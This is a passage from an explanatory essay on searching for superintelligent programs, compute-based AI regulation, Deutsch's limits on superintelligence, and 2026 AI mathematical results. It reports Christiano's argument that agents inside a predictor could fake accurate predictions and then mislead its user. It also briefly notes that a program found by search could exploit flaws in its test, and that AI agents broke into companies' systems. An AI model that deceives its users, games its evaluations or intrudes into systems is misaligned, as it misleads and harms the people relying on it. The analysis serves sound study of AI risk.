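The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) described this search in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He adapted a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that contains every possible book. In Husfeldt's version, the books contain all possible programs, and every room has a computer to run them. Most of the programs are rubbish. One prints "Hello, world!", and another is Eliza, a simple chat program from 1966.

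Husfeldt accepts that some volume describes a mind far better than any human one. He thinks it unlikely, and rather smug to believe, that evolution on one planet has already produced nearly the best problem-solver that logic allows. The volume describing this better mind is the monster of his title, and he doubts that anyone will find it.

The program that prints "Hello, world!" is 23 characters long in Lisp, a programming language with an alphabet of at most 128 characters. Husfeldt calculates that a computer performing a billion operations a second since the Big Bang would not yet have looked at every possible 13-character text.

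Faster machines help little, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible texts. The table below uses the usual 8 bits per character.

| Search | Texts tried | Length covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 texts a second for a year | about 3 × 10^25 | 85 bits, or about 11 characters |
| One text for every operation the observable universe could have performed | about 10^120 | 400 bits, or about 50 characters |

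The second row uses the physicist Seth Lloyd's 2002 estimate that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Running the search in the first row on a million supercomputers instead of one would add only 20 bits, or two and a half characters, to the length of program it could cover.

Even these figures understate the work, since they allow only one operation for each text. A real search would have to run each program and judge the result. Some programs never stop, and because the halting problem is undecidable, the searcher could not identify them all in advance.

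Nobody knows how long the shortest superintelligent program is. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, though much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A program that learns could be far shorter than one that already contains its knowledge. But a search using all the computation in Lloyd's universe could find it only if it fit into 50 characters. A command of that length can start a training run on a computer that already holds the right software, but the search would have to find that software too.

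### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a cleverer way to try every program. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers that multiply to a given number. The method runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. Programs that never stop don't hold up the search, because they can't use more than their share.

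If a program of ℓ bits would solve the problem in t steps, Levin's search solves it in about 2^ℓ × t steps, plus the time for checking answers. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program's length and does not grow with the size of the problem. Theorists usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody knows what that program is.

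In practice, the constant makes Levin's search too slow to use. If an 80-bit program, ten characters long, could solve a problem in a thousandth of a second, Levin's search could take 2^80 times as long, or about 38 trillion years. For a program of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10^301. Hutter, who defined AIXI, later found a method that reduces the factor to 5 but adds a fixed start-up time that is also astronomically long.

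Levin's search also needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, and no such check exists for superintelligence. Comparing a single candidate with tens of thousands of experts would take ten years. A searcher could use a fixed examination instead, but the search would then return whichever program passed it first, which might be one that exploits a flaw in the examination.

Even in less extreme cases, Genewein and colleagues write, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Chess programs improved by searching better, using quick estimates of who is winning and rules of thumb that discard most lines of play.

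### Agents inside an unlimited search

Even with unlimited computing power, an exhaustive search might have a stranger problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised it in his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He considered a predictor that, like AIXI, gives weight to every program and halves that weight for each extra bit of length.

Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that predictors of this kind exist elsewhere, and that the predictors give weight to what happens at certain easily described places in the beings' universe. They could then make those places match the predictor's observations for a long time, and give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it. Agents inside the predictor's own hypotheses would then have some control over its user's decisions.

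This matters only if the agents' program has enough weight compared with an honest one. An honest program has to describe the laws of our universe, and it needs extra bits to pick out the particular thermometer or camera whose readings the predictor receives. The agents can choose a place that is easy to describe and concentrate on predictors whose decisions matter to them. If the honest program took 500 bits and the agents' program took 490, the agents' program would have 1,024 times the weight.

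The first reason to doubt this argument is that those lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The agents would also have to anticipate a predictor more powerful than any computer they could build. And a program loses all its weight once it makes a definite prediction that turns out false, so each can mislead the predictor only once, though that might be enough. The argument is coherent, but no physical machine could run the search it describes. Any search with a realistic time limit would cut off these programs long before life evolved in them.

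### The library has structure

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) replied to Husfeldt in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*. He agreed that exhaustive search is hopeless, and that no other search would do better if the library had no structure. But an argument that assumes no structure also rules out things that do happen. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used one to argue that Darwinian evolution is impossible. People also could not write useful programs if the library had no structure, because they would have to find them by luck.

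Structure can greatly shorten a search. Suppose someone is guessing the 23-character "Hello, world!" program and learns after each guess how many characters are right. They can fix one position at a time, trying at most 128 characters in each, and finish within 2,944 guesses. Without that information, they might need 128^23 guesses, or about 3 × 10^48. A search for an ordinary program seldom gets such feedback, because a program with one bracket missing usually fails as completely as gibberish does. The difficulty of a search therefore depends heavily on the kind of program one searches among.

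Husfeldt had already conceded that nature found a path through the library to the human brain by small changes over hundreds of millions of years, but he objected that we don't know how to recognise that path or follow it efficiently. Häggström thought nature's success very suggestive, and added that people can also use their intelligence to make large, deliberate jumps.

Repeating evolution's search for intelligence would take far more computing power than any existing machine has. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drawing on his 2012 paper with Carl Shulman, estimated the computation needed to re-run a billion years of nervous-system evolution. To finish in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputers perform somewhat more than 10^18, about a ten-trillionth of even the low estimate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting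 AI used a total of about 10^41 operations, which would take such a supercomputer about three million billion years. Cotra gave this estimate only about a tenth of the weight in the forecast, because engineers would probably find a method that needs less computation.

The estimates could be too high, since engineers could select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do. They could also be too low, because they come from counting nerve cells, and Husfeldt notes that the creatures would also need a simulated environment to compete in. Shulman and Bostrom also point out a selection effect. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it does so on only one planet in a trillion. If the odds are that low, a single re-run would almost certainly fail. The separate evolution of clever crows and octopuses is some evidence against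 such extreme luck, though neither has produced anything like human science.

Copying a brain would avoid the search. In the discussion below his post, Häggström argued that setting up a simulated brain is more like copying a book than hunting for one, so the effort should grow roughly in proportion to the brain's size. Husfeldt agreed that he had no proof that it would grow faster. But another reader pointed out that a copied human brain is not yet a superintelligence.

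### Machine learning as a search

Machine learning searches among programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. Changing one of these numbers slightly usually changes the output slightly, so a program that is a little better gives a slightly smaller error. This is much closer to the helpful feedback in the guessing example than the feedback from a missing bracket is.

Suppose the greenhouse owner wants to predict how much an hour of heating warms the air. The program starts with a guess of 5 degrees, and the thermometer shows a rise of 3. The guess was too high, so the training procedure lowers it a little and repeats the test. For a large neural network, the procedure calculates for every number in the network at once whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, then changes each one slightly in that direction. A network with a billion 16-bit numbers has 2^(16 billion)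 possible settings, and training might visit a million of them.

In 2015 Husfeldt noted that the field was moving from symbolic reasoning to machine learning. He thought machine learning was unlikely to lead to superintelligence because it did not aim to model how minds work. The first commenter on Häggström's post replied that researchers were switching because the new methods worked better.

That reader was right about the direction, and machine learning has gone much further through the library than Husfeldt expected. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in one batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for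 them. These achievements are all narrower than outperforming tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything, so nobody has yet found Husfeldt's monster.

Machine learning has also done so with far less computation than evolution. A training run of 10^26 operations uses a million billionth of the computation that Cotra estimates evolution used. This comparison overstates machine learning's advantage, because language models learn from text written by people, whom evolution had to produce first.

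### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

Husfeldt's deeper worry was that for many problems, decades of research had found nothing better than exhaustive search. Computer scientists express this in conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems, answers are quick to check but no method always finds them quickly. Häggström thought P ≠ NP was probably true, but didn't see why it should prevent anyone from finding a superintelligent program, since people accomplish a great deal without solving every case of the hardest problems.

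Husfeldt also cited a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, roughly, the worst-case time needed to solve one standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. A refutation would weaken one of the reasons for Husfeldt's pessimism, though it would not make the puzzles easy.

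In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that formalises this kind of worry. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as needed of how people behave in various situations. The engineer has to find a program of limited length whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. They prove that a method which always did this efficiently would also efficiently solve a problem known to be hard, and conclude that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They argue that the systems companies build in the near future will be decoys that resemble human minds only superficially.

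In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. In effect, it lets the pairs of situations and behaviours follow any pattern, including patterns as hard to learn as a good cipher. Human behaviour is one pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for the biases of actual learning systems, which learn some patterns much more easily than others.

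The objection succeeds. School timetabling is also intractable in general, yet schools produce timetables every year because the cases they face are not the worst ones. Language models already give suitable answers to ordinary questions far more often than chance. This falls well short of a human mind, as van Rooij and colleagues can reply, but their theorem requires only performance noticeably better than chance. Like the undecidability of harm, the theorem rules out only a method that works in every case.

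### Training operations as a measure of danger

If good programs are hard to find, the effort spent finding one might indicate how capable it is. Several laws and bills use this idea. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the 2025 U.S. Senate bill both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

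The number of operations is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models have tended to improve predictably as it increases. It also excludes phones and greenhouse controllers without anyone having to define intelligence. But counting the steps of a search doesn't measure how good the search was.

That omission has become serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

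Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this kind of progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the number of operations needed to train a neural network to match one well-known image-recognition program fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Hardware improving at its historical rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

For recent general-purpose models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made an estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score C for each model. They then assumed that

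C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability increases with log F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which developers had trained with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a developer needs only about a sixth as many operations to reach the same capability.

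The estimate is very uncertain. All three model families used to estimate k are versions of Meta's Llama. Taken separately, they imply yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Most rates in that range would still quickly make a fixed legal threshold obsolete. The table includes the older estimate of 3 times a year cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

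| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in two years for what now takes 10^26 | Time for the need to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that laws use a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs instead of 10^26. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the higher figure alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the lower threshold would become as lenient as the current one is now in only about 15 months.

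David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports him saying that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use. Kaplan's article, published four days after he said this, suggests that the gap is much smaller for at least one leading developer. The concern about small companies remains, and it grows as the threshold is lowered, because a threshold low enough to cover efficient developers also covers inefficient ones whose models are weak.

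A count of training operations also leaves out the computing done after training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that no model completed the attack until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. The same trained model can therefore go from harmless to dangerous when its token budget is raised.

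Hardware still matters. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes serving customers and running the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

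In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × R^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times the labour with the same computing power makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider limits on research computing. The exponents are a modelling choice, but it is hard to dispute that computing power limits progress, because somebody has to test an idea for a better algorithm before knowing whether it works.

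The effects of better algorithms and bigger computers are also hard to separate. Tom Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his made-up example, one design saves about a tenth of the computation in a small run but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that the gain is the same at every size, so they may credit algorithms alone with progress that also required large computers.

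A regulator could instead measure the program that the search produced. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss without using more operations, so pretraining loss would reflect the improvement that an operation count misses. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

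## Is superintelligence more than speed and memory?

A better search might one day find a program that thinks better than any person. David Deutsch, who proposed the principle about simulating physical systems, argues that such a program could surpass people only in speed, memory and knowledge, and that people could in principle understand every idea it had. His argument depends on a conjecture about minds that doesn't follow from the theory of computation. Even if the conjecture is true, machines with a large enough lead in speed and numbers could leave people as helpless as if the machines were beyond their understanding.

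### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they could, in principle, create and understand any explanation that any other mind could. An explanation gives the reason something happens, whereas a rule may only specify what to do about it. The greenhouse controller can follow the rule "Open the vent above 26 degrees", but somebody had to think of the explanation, which is that heat damages tomato pollen.

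In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch infers that every thinking being, whether made of cells or silicon, must create explanations this way. That includes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that really thinks. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

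In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so only a lack of speed or memory can limit it. If someone builds a faster machine, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

The software half of the question is whether some ideas are permanently beyond human understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Deutsch names as an opponent, thinks that aliens with suitably adapted brains might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain is still a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so people could add whatever part they lacked.

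### A universal computer need not explain anything

It is easy to confuse Deutsch's claim with the universality of computation, but they are different claims about different things.

| | Universality of computation | Universal explainers |
|---|---|---|
| What has the ability | A machine | A mind, which for Deutsch is a running program |
| The ability | To run any program that somebody supplies | To create and understand any explanation |
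| Status | Proved for Turing machines | A conjecture |
| Does the greenhouse controller have it, given unlimited memory? | Yes | No |

Deutsch himself distinguishes universal computation from AGI. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the universality of computation proves AGI is possible. But he also says that an AGI would be qualitatively different from all other programs because it could create explanations, and that nobody yet knew how to write one.

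He told Patel that one could program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its nerve cells. If so, an ape's brain is good enough hardware for physics, and the ape fails to learn quantum mechanics only because it has the wrong program. The universality of the human brain therefore doesn't rule out a mind with a better program that could understand things people can't.

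Deutsch thinks that a mind that can explain anything could improve only in speed, memory and knowledge. This assumes that people can already explain anything. He defends the assumption by asking anyone who believes in a limit to explain why it exists. That is a fair answer to vague talk of mysteries, but being unable to explain a limit is weak evidence that there is none. Deutsch also points out in the 2012 essay that the relevant difference between humans and chimpanzees must lie in a tiny part of their DNA. If such a small change once produced a new kind of mind, it would be rash to rule out another.

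### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

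Deutsch can accept speed and collective superintelligence, so the dispute is about quality superintelligence. Bostrom's main evidence comes from animals. Elephants and chimpanzees are intelligent, but there is little reason to think that faster or more numerous chimpanzees would invent algebra. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Bostrom also considers people who are generally capable but lack one specialised ability, such as those who see and reason well but cannot recognise faces. There could be other specialised abilities that every human lacks.

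Chess provides a small, measurable example of quality beating speed. In matches that DeepMind reported in 2018, its machine-learning program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for the conventional program Stockfish. AlphaZero was better at choosing which positions to examine, and it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest.

Deutsch would class that judgement as knowledge, which people can acquire. The chess result doesn't refute him, but it means that speed and memory aren't a machine's only possible advantages. Two programs on identical hardware can differ enormously in what they achieve, and a person who could in principle learn the better program's methods may need years to do it.

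Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to build the other two, so in the long run they could all achieve the same things. He thinks this is also true of present-day humans, provided that we can build a superintelligence at all. This is close to Deutsch's position, but Bostrom distinguishes what a mind could eventually achieve from what it can do now, and he thinks the three forms may differ greatly in what they can do now.

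### Running a superintelligence with pencil and paper

A popular argument for Deutsch's conclusion starts from Turing's clerk. A person with enough pencils and paper could carry out any program by hand, including a superintelligent one, so people could think whatever it thinks.

This would take far too long to be practical. Carlsmith estimated the brain's work at around 10^15 operations a second. A clerk who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of thought. A small language model with seven billion internal numbers needs roughly 14 billion operations for each token, so the clerk would need about 440 years to produce one token.

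The argument fails even with unlimited time, because carrying out a program is different from understanding what it does. Turing wrote a chess program before any machine could run it, and in 1952 he played a game by working through its rules on paper, taking about half an hour over each move. Somebody who had never heard of chess could have done the same. If the rules had been those of a modern chess program, that person would have produced brilliant moves without knowing that they were playing a game or why the moves were good.

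Deutsch's argument is better than this, because he imagines a brain running the program, with added speed and memory, instead of a clerk following it. But he also argues in his 2012 essay that a person is the running program, not the computer that runs it. On that view, if a human brain ran an AGI's program, the AGI would be the one that understood. The brain's original owner might understand no more than the clerk. The argument then proves only that a human brain could run a better mind.

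People might instead extend their minds gradually, learning as they went, until they could understand what had once been beyond them. Deutsch seems to have this in mind when he talks of adding devices to the brain, and nothing in physics obviously forbids it. A much-altered person could then one day understand a superintelligence, but anyone who had to decide this year whether to trust one would have to do so with the brain they have now.

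### Why some people explain so much more than others

Patel raised a simpler objection, asking why people differ so widely in what they manage to explain if everyone is a universal explainer. He cited a survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at its lowest level of literacy, and asked whether those people could have invented the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch said that people could understand quantum computing unless they had brain damage, but that some would have to learn far more than the theory itself. He compared them with a man who often says he would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing in the man's brain prevents him from learning it, but he never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to migrate. Similarly, someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and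 fear instead of logic would need to absorb much of another culture before quantum computing made sense.

Patel then brought up identical twins adopted by different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days, which suggests that inherited differences in the brain matter a great deal. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers control for only a few of the possible causes. He suggested that the real cause might be how adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half, perhaps because they unconsciously respond to some trait that identical twins share.

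That is possible, but it is a weak reply by Deutsch's own standard. He asks others to explain why a limit exists, but his reply relies on a cause nobody has identified. The inherited-differences theory at least makes a prediction that the twin studies support.

Still, the objection doesn't refute Deutsch. Inherited differences might consist only of things he allows, such as faster processing or a larger working memory, and his claim is about what people could explain with enough of both. This makes the claim very hard to test and a poor guide to what people will actually do. Deutsch already accepts that universal explainers can differ enormously in productivity. He wrote in 2012 that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil.

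### What more computing power gives an AI

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column explains each advantage by comparing digital minds with people.

| Advantage | For an AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Can take in several books in seconds | Needs hours for one book |
| Thinking speed | Rises with faster chips, or more of them | Nearly fixed |
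| Working memory and memorisation | Can memorise large parts of the internet | Keeps a few items in mind at once |
| Moving between computers | Can change to better hardware, perhaps while running | Stays in one brain |
| Copying | Exact, including everything learned so far | Must teach each pupil from the beginning |
| Sharing experience | Copies can pool what they learn directly | Must put it into words |

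Some of an AI's advantages go beyond speed and memory, because it could be copied and its copies could share what they learn. Suppose it takes ten years to train an engineer to run a national power grid. Training a thousand engineers then takes a combined ten thousand years. If an AI also took ten years to learn the job, making 999 more would take only as long as copying the files, and anything one copy learned could reach the others within a day.

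Deutsch notes that each running copy of an AI needs a computer, so an AI that copies itself has to share its hardware or obtain more. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold each year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the result down. If that growth lasted for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI, more than there are people, for every copy they can run today.

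Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. They leave open whether identical copies would work well together, since human groups gain much of their strength from specialising. Copies also can't divide up steps that must be done in order. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy could, although faster copies would get through those steps sooner.

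Their list of limits also has six entries:

- **Physics:** no signal travels faster than light, and erasing information costs energy.
- **Real time:** an experiment that no simulation can replace takes as long as it takes.
- **Physical manipulation:** building things uses time, energy and materials.
- **Ignorance:** nobody can measure everything, or anything with perfect precision.
- **Complexity:** some problems need too much computation, at least in their worst cases.
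- **Logic:** some questions are undecidable.

These limits apply to any mind, including a human one, but they don't determine how far below the limits people are.

Digital minds may also have weaknesses. The researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form deep, simple models of the world. A machine that can take in everything might never need such models, and so might not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to have given AI systems at least some of these models, though Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

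### A counterexample that people had missed

Mathematics is a good place to look for differences in quality, because proofs are easy to compare and people have worked on some problems for generations. One such problem was solved in late 2026.

It concerns transformations that leave part of a space in place. A quarter turn of a flat sheet sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x), and moves every line through the centre to a different line. With complex numbers, which include a number i whose square is −1, there is an exception. The turn sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is just i times (1, −i), so that line stays where it is. In any space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation has such a line if one allows complex numbers. The invariant subspace problem asks what happens in the standard space of infinitely many dimensions, called Hilbert space. Does every linear transformation that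 stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor map a smaller part of the space into itself? (The part must be closed under limits, and the single point zero doesn't count.)

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that the answer is yes for one important class of transformations, and in 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to a much larger class. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found that the answer is no in some spaces more general than Hilbert space. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer is yes in Hilbert space, but withdrew it when others found a gap. Enflo's *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023) also argues that the answer is yes there.

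A transformation need not leave any such part in place. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof that constructs one that doesn't. An internal research version of its model Claude had found the proof on November 14. Claude began with finite blocks, in which repeating the transformation enough times turns everything into zero. It joined copies of the same block with small disturbances and took the limit as the blocks grew. While working on the proof, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on an easier version of the problem, and it changed how the blocks fit together.

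Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted a formal version. The site Go Check Yourself then ran that version through three separate checkers and confirmed that it proves the right statement (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a walkthrough for human readers.

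This fits Deutsch's view well. The argument is short, it builds on earlier work, and specialists understood it almost at once. Even if the AI had a better kind of mind, it produced nothing here that ours can't understand. People may have missed the counterexample partly because the published human attempts of 2013 and 2023 tried to prove the opposite answer.

But understanding a proof is much easier than finding one. A chess beginner can follow a champion's winning combination once somebody explains it, but will still lose the next game. Five pages were well within human speed and memory, yet capable specialists had not found them in decades of work. The AI didn't find them by trying every possible text, because all the computation in Lloyd's universe could cover only 50 characters that way. It must have had good judgement about what to try, whether or not it was better than a mathematician's.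 Claude was already working on the proof when it read OpenAI's construction on November 5, so the work took at least nine days. In that time a fast AI, perhaps making many attempts in parallel, could do what would take people a great deal of effort, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether it succeeded through the quality of its thinking or its speed.

Other results from 2026 leave the same ambiguity. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. This 1939 conjecture holds that a certain kind of formula can always be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the counterexample fitted in a 216-character post. By mid-August, Anthropic (2026) had reported a new result by Claude on the Riemann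 zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude initially expressed doubt about its finding, and reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

They also count against a prediction in Deutsch's 2019 essay, which argues that developers who want a program that creates new explanations will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. Developers kept training models that way, and the models found constructions that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Deutsch could answer that a counterexample isn't an explanation, but Badea found enough of an idea in Claude's construction to write it up for others to learn from.

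### A proof that nobody has understood

The five-page proof may be a misleading sample, because people notice and retell the results that they can follow. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean code and covers a more general form of the hypothesis. (It follows that the 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false will run for ever.)

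The proof has no version for human readers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician who studied 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish it. People know that the hypothesis is true but not why, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone ever will.

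Deutsch could fairly call this a shortage of speed and memory. Each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by rules that a student could learn, and someone may yet find a shorter version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* had already reported in early November that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI-generated proofs.

Some short statements can be proved, but only by proofs too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. To see why, suppose a program could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. We could then find out whether any given Turing machine halts by checking every possible proof up to that length. If none proved that the machine halts, it would run for ever. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no program can calculate such a maximum. A faster mind with a larger memory could study some of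 the proofs that are too long for us. Deutsch is right that only speed and memory would separate us from such a mind, but no unaided person could ever make up the difference.

### When a difference of degree is enough

In 1532 fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of an army of thousands. Disease and civil war had already weakened the empire. The Spaniards had the same kind of mind as the Incas, who were capable of understanding steel, horses and gunpowder, as many later did. But that capability helped the Incas very little on the day of the capture.

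A large enough difference of degree can therefore matter as much as a difference of kind, at least when there is a deadline, as in a conflict or an emergency. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 114 years to think during a one-hour crisis meeting. The officials in the meeting might not have time to understand its plan, even if they could understand any plan it made given a few decades.

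Deutsch considers this worry a fallacy, because the technology that speeds up AI will speed up human thought as well. That may eventually happen, but for now a company can move an AI to faster chips as soon as it can buy them, while nobody knows how to make a human brain run even twice as fast. Using AI as a tool narrows the gap, as long as the AI is trustworthy and people can judge its advice. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to benefit people, but to benefit AIs disproportionately.

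An advantage in thinking helps most in tasks where thinking is the slow part, such as mathematics or the search for flaws in software. It helps much less where progress depends on slow processes in the outside world, as in plant breeding, where a breeder who thought a million times as fast as any rival would still have to wait for the tomatoes to grow.

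## How have ordinary computers caused serious harm?

A machine can do serious harm without being smarter than people. Decades before AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, ordinary programs had killed hospital patients and jammed a large part of the internet. Another program probably wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges. The damage came from what the computers controlled or how many other computers they could reach. General-purpose computation contributed less directly, by letting outsiders reprogram a machine to do something new.

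### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target. A turntable moved either magnets that spread the electrons or the X-ray target and a filter that absorbed much of the output into the beam's path. If the stronger beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it hit the patient at almost full intensity.

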